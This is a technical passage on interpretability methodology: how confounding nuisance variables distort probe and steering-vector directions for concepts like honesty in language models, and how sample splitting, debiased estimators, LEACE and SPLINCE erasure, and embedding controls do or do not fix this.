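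The control probes use the same folds as the real probes, but their labels are either random for each position or shuffled within each position. The real probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B had a mean AUC of 0.836 across 25 tasks, compared with 0.615 for the random labels and 0.552 for the shuffled ones.

The 0.615 is a held-out score for meaningless labels. Splitting by question can't bring it down to 0.5, because each position has the same label in the training and test questions. The control probes used penalties chosen for the real probes. Tuning the penalties for the control probes instead might have raised their scores, though probably not to 0.836.

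### Patterns that are in both parts

Sample splitting cannot reveal a nuisance variable that accompanies the label throughout the data. The direction that mixed honesty with obedience still had an AUC of 0.96 on held-out data. Splitting by source helps only if the relationship between honesty and obedience differs between sources.

In another example from Kirin's paper, a small network that compared two replies was 94.9% accurate on 8,552 pairs from a separate test set, but the preferred reply always came first. Reversing the order reduced accuracy to 19.2%. The network had mostly learned to favour the first reply, and averaging its scores over both orders gave 64.7% accuracy. No way of dividing the pairs would have revealed this, because the order was the same in every test pair.

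Differences in how researchers collected the two classes can have the same effect. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, a probe on captions had an AUC of 0.996, which fell to 0.730 once the text of both classes had the same format.

Sample splitting also can't reveal that a method is performing a computation itself, rather than finding it in the network, if the method can perform the same computation on new data. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear alignment maps did this in networks with random weights.

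## What does orthogonalization fix?

Unlike sample splitting, orthogonalization can deal with a nuisance variable that is correlated with the label throughout the data, if the researcher has measured that variable. The researcher predicts the label and the activation from the nuisance variable, subtracts both predictions, and looks for the concept in what remains.

### Three meanings of "orthogonal"

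Two vectors are orthogonal if they are perpendicular, so that u · v = 0. Statisticians often call two variables orthogonal if they are uncorrelated across examples. An estimation formula is Neyman orthogonal if small errors in modelling the nuisance variables have no first-order effect on the estimate.

Scores along perpendicular vectors can be correlated. In the earlier example, honesty adds u to an activation and obedience adds a perpendicular vector v. Of the honest replies, 80% are obedient, compared with only 20% of the dishonest ones. If half of all replies are honest, the scores along u and v have a correlation of 0.6. In general, the covariance between the scores along two directions a and b is aᵀΣb, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is zero for every perpendicular pair only if the activations have the same variance in every direction.

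Making concept directions perpendicular is not a reliable fix. The difference of means gives u + 0.6v for honesty and v + 0.6u for obedience. Removing the obedience direction from the honesty direction leaves 0.59u − 0.09v, which removes slightly too much v and has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with u. If u and v were 60 degrees apart, with their lengths unchanged, the similarity would be only 0.73.

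### The debiased estimator

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, want the effect of one variable while controlling for many others. Their main example is the partially linear model:

Y = θD + g(X) + e

D = m(X) + V

Y is the outcome, D is the variable of interest, and X stands for the nuisance variables. The effect θ enters linearly, but g and m can be any functions. The noise e has a mean of zero for all values of D and X. V is the part of D that X doesn't predict, and it has a mean of zero for every value of X.

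The obvious approach is to learn an estimate ĝ, subtract it from Y and regress the result on D. The error in θ is then about

E[m(X)(g(X) − ĝ(X))] / E[D²]

so it is proportional to the error in ĝ. That error doesn't average out, because machine learning methods deliberately accept some bias in exchange for less noise.

The debiased approach also models D. Let ℓ(X) be the average of Y for a given X, which equals θm(X) + g(X). Subtracting it from Y leaves

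Y − ℓ(X) = θ(D − m(X)) + e

so θ is the slope from regressing one residual on the other:

θ̂ = Σ(D − m̂)(Y − ℓ̂) / Σ(D − m̂)²

This slope sets the average of the following expression, called a score, to zero:

ψ = (D − m(X)) · [Y − ℓ(X) − θ(D − m(X))]

To see how errors affect it, suppose that ℓ̂ = ℓ + a and m̂ = m + b, where a and b can depend on X. At the true θ, the score becomes (V − b)(e − a + θb). Since V and e average zero for every X, the terms with only one error disappear, leaving

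E[ψ] = E[ab] − θE[b²]

Neyman orthogonality means that only products of errors remain. If both functions are off by 0.1, each product is about 0.01. Ahrens and colleagues list scores with this property for six common kinds of target, so researchers rarely need to derive their own.

The usual condition is that both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of examples. Their products then shrink faster than n^(−1/2), the rate at which ordinary sampling error shrinks. With 10,000 examples, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and n^(−1/2) is 0.01, so the errors in the two functions can be fairly large before they matter.

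The calculation also assumes that a and b are unrelated to the noise in the examples used to estimate θ, which is why the method needs cross-fitting. Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial ĝ that adds to g a tiny share of each example's own deviation from it. This ĝ approaches g almost as fast as sampling error shrinks, but if the same examples are used to fit ĝ and estimate θ, the error in θ grows without limit relative to sampling error. In their simulation, cross-fitting removes the bias.

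### Recovering the honesty direction

To estimate a direction, take the activation h as Y, the honesty label c as D and obedience s as X. Each of the 4,096 numbers in h is a separate outcome, so θ becomes a vector. The function m(s) is the share of honest replies at each level of obedience, 0.8 among obedient replies and 0.2 among disobedient ones. Without noise, the calculation looks like this:

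| Reply | Share of replies | Activation | Label minus its prediction | Activation minus its prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, obedient | 40% | u + v | 0.2 | 0.2u |
| Honest, disobedient | 10% | u | 0.8 | 0.8u |
| Dishonest, obedient | 10% | v | −0.8 | −0.8u |
| Dishonest, disobedient | 40% | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2u |

In every row, the last column is u times the column before it, so the regression returns exactly u. If the network has no honesty variable, u is zero and the regression returns zero, whereas the difference of means returns 0.6v.

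With noise, the estimate is zero only on average. For 200 replies whose activations are pure noise with variance 1, the estimated vector would have a length of about 11, compared with 9 for the difference of means. The adjusted estimate is noisier because it uses only part of the variation in the label. If the researcher then scales the vector to length 1, they can't tell from the result that it should have been zero. They still need to test on new replies whether the direction separates honest from dishonest ones that are equally obedient.

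With one yes-or-no nuisance variable, such as obedience, the researcher could get the same answer by calculating the difference of means separately for obedient and disobedient replies and averaging the two results. Orthogonalization is useful when the nuisance variables include length, topic and probability, because few replies will match on all of them.

The benefit also depends on how accurate the two models are. Suppose the researcher takes m to be 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, and misjudges the average activation at each level of obedience by 0.1v, underestimating the effect of obedience. The estimate is then 0.94u + 0.06v. The 0.06 is the product of the two errors, 0.01, divided by the variance of the leftover label, about 0.17. Subtracting an equally inaccurate ĝ and taking the difference of means would leave 0.12v, so the debiased method only halves the contamination. With errors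 of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the debiased method leaves 0.0006v and the simpler one leaves 0.012v.

### What happens with real activations

No published study appears to have tested a cross-fitted debiased estimator on probes or steering vectors. Zhou and Gerych (2026) ran the closest experiment, in *ConceptBasis*, using embeddings (output vectors) from a network that matches images with text. They had a language model label every image for 256 visual concepts, then compared directions computed from group averages with directions from a regression on all 256 labels at once. For each concept, the regression adjusts linearly for the other 255.

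Orthogonalization reduced the typical cosine similarity between two concepts' directions from 0.171 to 0.111, as one would expect if concepts that often occur together, such as "red" and "apple", had been pulling each other's directions closer. The drop doesn't prove that the new directions are more accurate, since nobody knows the true ones. The new directions were also hardly more useful. When Zhou and Gerych added up an image's scores for ten of its attributes and searched 278 images for the best match, the right image was in the top five 57.5% of the time, compared with 57.2% before.

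Zhou and Gerych then trained extra layers to make the adjusted directions more nearly perpendicular, which lowered the similarity to 0.057 and raised the search result to 72.8%. The training installed this structure, so it is not evidence about the original network. Their finished method also detected single concepts less well than group averages did, with an average AUC of 0.868 compared with 0.907. Some loss is natural, because a direction for "apple" that includes some "red" is a better detector wherever apples are usually red. A researcher who chooses between adjusted and unadjusted directions by their AUC on similar data will therefore tend to choose the unadjusted ones, even though they mix concepts.

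The experiment lacks cross-fitting, and its regression penalty introduces the kind of bias that a debiased estimator is meant to remove.

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, show how large the problem can be. They looked for a direction for grammatical number in three language models. In their training data, 95% of plural subjects came with a relative clause, as in "the boys that the father visits", and 95% of singular subjects came without one. The difference-of-means direction was 93.3% accurate on sentences with the same pattern, 50.0% when clauses and number were unrelated, and 6.0% when the pattern was reversed. These scores are close to the 95%, 50% and 5% that a detector of relative clauses would get.

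Their own method uses labels for the nuisance variable differently, fitting a shared direction and a separate perpendicular one for each type of sentence. At one layer of GPT-2, the shared direction was 90.9% accurate when clauses and number were unrelated and 84.5% accurate when the relationship was reversed. In Gemma-2B, the accuracies were 82.0% and 68.5%. The main comparison leaves out the simplest adjustment, taking the difference of means separately for sentences with and without a relative clause. The 5% of exceptions would make that possible, although the estimate would be about 2.3 times as noisy as without adjustment.

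### Erasing the nuisance variable

A researcher can also remove the nuisance variable from the activations before looking for the concept. LEACE, the 2023 method that can make a label linearly unreadable, finds the matrix P that changes the activations as little as possible while satisfying

PΣ_hs = 0

where Σ_hs is the covariance between the activations and the label to be erased. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the direction that covaries with the label, and undoes the rescaling.

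In the example without noise, erasing obedience with LEACE turns each activation into (c − 0.6s)u, apart from a constant. The difference of means for honesty is then 0.64u, which is shorter than u but points in the right direction. LEACE estimates obedience from the activation and subtracts it, so it works on new replies without obedience labels. With noise, the estimate is imperfect and the result no longer lies exactly along u.

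In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) add a second condition, that their method must leave the activations' covariance with a chosen task label unchanged. They call the method SPLICE, while *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) calls it SPLINCE.

This condition is harmful when the goal is to find an honesty direction. The covariance with the honesty label points along u + 0.6v, so SPLINCE would make the obedience label unreadable but preserve the contaminated direction. If u were zero, the two conditions would contradict each other, since one requires removing v and the other requires keeping it.

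SPLINCE suits a different purpose, which is to remove a concept from a working network without damaging a related task. Holstege and colleagues tried to remove gender stereotypes about professions from three Llama models while keeping factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". The table shows how much a one-unit increase in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", where 1 means no effect:

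| Model | Stereotype, original | LEACE | SPLINCE | Factual, original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods nearly removed the effect of stereotypes, and SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect. But SPLINCE made the factual effect much larger than the original in two models and smaller in the third, so preserving a covariance does not necessarily preserve behaviour.

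Holstege and colleagues prove that the choice between the two methods makes no difference when a linear classifier is retrained on the altered activations without a penalty on its weights. The choice does matter when the later layers stay fixed, as they do in most interpretability experiments. The researchers applied the methods to the last layer, and report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers.

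### From a direction to an effect

*One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) proposes the same estimator for social scientists who want to measure a concept's effect, such as how a respectful tone in a message affects the reader's response. The network is only a measuring instrument here, because the outcome is the reader's response and not the network's output.

The first stage uses pairs of texts that differ, ideally, only in the concept. Sood takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the few directions along which these differences are largest. Each activation then splits into a concept coordinate z, its position along those directions, and a perpendicular remainder r. Four diagnostics test whether the split is reasonable:

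- Low rank: do a few directions account for most of the differences?
- Stability: do two random halves of the pairs, or different kinds of text, give similar directions?
- Alignment: does z rise when people or another model judge that the concept has increased?
- Entanglement: does z also follow length, sentiment, topic or other concepts?

The researcher classifies the directions as clean, noisy or absent based on the results. If they are absent, the researcher should not claim to have isolated the concept. Most label-informed methods have no option to declare a concept's directions absent. Sood gives no numerical thresholds, so the classification is partly a matter of judgement.

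The diagnostics also depend on what the researcher has measured. If every honest reply in the pairs is also obedient and no dishonest one is, the differences will all be close to u + v. They will pass the tests for low rank, stability and alignment, and the test for entanglement will reveal the problem only if the researcher has measured obedience.

In the second stage, z takes the place of D, and X consists of r together with any other known influences on the outcome. This requires four assumptions:

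- Once the controls are fixed, the remaining variation in z is as good as random.
- The outcome responds to z in a roughly linear way.
- Natural differences in z act like deliberate changes to it.
- The controls don't determine z almost completely.

The printed score needs a small correction because it subtracts g where the debiased formula subtracts ℓ. With g, an error b in m shifts the score's average by −θE[bm], a first-order effect. A researcher who predicts Y from the controls estimates ℓ and avoids the problem.

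Sood reports no experiments, so it is unclear how often real concepts would pass the first stage or how well the second would work. Sood defines θ narrowly, as the local effect of moving along the chosen directions in one particular network, so another network or another set of text pairs would define a different quantity. An accurate estimate of θ therefore doesn't show that "respect" is the right name for z. If the outcome is the network's own output, the researcher can also change z directly by steering, which avoids the first assumption but risks producing unusual activations.

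### When the controls reveal the label

Controlling for the rest of an activation is a problem because its thousands of numbers may predict the concept coordinate almost perfectly. The residual D − m(X) is then close to zero, and the estimator divides by its square.

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) had this problem when they controlled for text embeddings in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. They generated 607,500 texts by steering three language models with sparse autoencoder features at 25 strengths. For each feature, they compared the fifth of texts where it was most intense with the fifth where it was least intense. The embeddings predicted almost perfectly which group a text was in.

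Their solution is to predict each number in the embedding from the group and keep only the residual as a control. They tested it on simulated outcomes with a true average effect of 5. For features that steered well, the average size of the bias across the three models was 3.9 to 4.3 with the full embeddings and 1.2 to 1.6 with the residuals. Dropping only the direction in which the embeddings varied most gave an average bias size of 1.0 to 1.2.

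These results favour the correction, because Feldman and colleagues calculated the simulated outcomes from the residuals. The method also removes D from X, whereas the debiased estimator removes X from D. In the honesty example, this would replace obedience s with s − (0.2 + 0.6c), which is uncorrelated with honesty. A linear regression that controls for the new variable gives u + 0.6v, the same as with no control. The simulation couldn't reveal this problem, because its outcomes depended only on the group, noise and embeddings from which the average group differences had already been removed.

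Feldman and colleagues prove a limit on the bias, but it depends on how much the texts' other properties still differ between the groups once the new controls are fixed. A researcher working with real data wouldn't know that quantity. The correction can also be unstable. For features that steered Qwen 2.5 7B poorly, the average bias was 1.78 with the full embeddings and 379 with the residuals.

Such difficulties can arise even when the groups overlap. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) simulated a case in which one hidden factor influences the treatment but never determines it. Replacing that factor with many noisy substitutes often pushed the estimated probabilities of treatment below 0.03 or above 0.97. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) suggests masking the words that define the treatment before calculating the embedding, which reduced bias in its simulations.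 This works for treatments that a list of words can define, but honesty can't be defined that way.

If honesty and obedience always coincide, as truth and the prescribed answer did in Jayabahu's ally conversations, no adjustment can separate them. The label left after adjustment is zero for every reply, so the formula becomes 0/0.

### Nuisance variables that survive the adjustment

Adjusting for obedience does not correct for likelihood if the researcher hasn't measured likelihood. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes a related point about training language models for new settings, where adjusting for what a model's representation contains does not account for differences in external variables.

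Imperfect measurement is nearly as serious a problem. Suppose another model labels the replies for obedience with 90% accuracy on every kind of reply. Among replies labeled obedient, 97% of the honest ones are obedient, compared with 69% of the dishonest ones. The same 28-point gap appears among replies labeled disobedient, so the adjusted direction is u + 0.28v, and the adjustment removes only about half of the original 0.6v.

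A linear adjustment can also leave nonlinear traces. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, Steier (2026) tried to separate a molecule's geometry from its composition (which atoms it contains) in ten networks that predict molecular properties. Steier fitted a linear model on the training folds to predict the activations from composition, then subtracted its predictions from the activations in all folds. Decision-tree probes could still predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, from the residuals with an R² of 0.68 to 0.95. Steier concludes that such probes are misleading here and recommends linear ones. But the trees could hardly have predicted mass on new molecules unless the residuals still contained information about composition, and a network's later layers might be able to use that information too.

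Steier's best check avoids the subtraction problem by comparing molecules made of exactly the same atoms. Composition can't distinguish such molecules, yet a linear classifier on the residuals ordered pairs of them correctly up to 94.6% of the time. An equivalent check for honesty would compare replies that match on obedience, likelihood and length.

Subtraction also needs null models. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) subtracts the part of a language model's activations that fixed word vectors predict, then probes the remainder. To check whether a drop in the probe's score is related to the words, it repeats the probing after removing a random part of the activations with the same share of variance, and again after assigning the word vectors to the wrong items before subtracting.

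Controlling for the rest of the activation distorts the estimated effect of a concept when the activation contains copies of that concept. Suppose the network stores honesty in two nearly identical coordinates, z₁ and z₂, and its output is z₁ + z₂. Raising honesty by one unit raises the output by 2, but the estimated effect of z₁ with the rest of the activation fixed is 1. If the copies are identical, the separate effect of z₁ can't be estimated.

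Finally, a supposed nuisance variable may be an effect of the concept. If honesty makes a model more obedient, then part of honesty's effect on the activations goes through obedience, and adjusting for obedience removes that part. Sood raises the same concern about using the remainder r as a control, and adds that doing so can create bias if something unmeasured influences both z and r. The four kinds of reply in the table would have the same frequencies and activations whether honesty caused obedience or the two merely occurred together, but u + 0.6v is the correct total effect of honesty on the activation only if honesty caused obedience.
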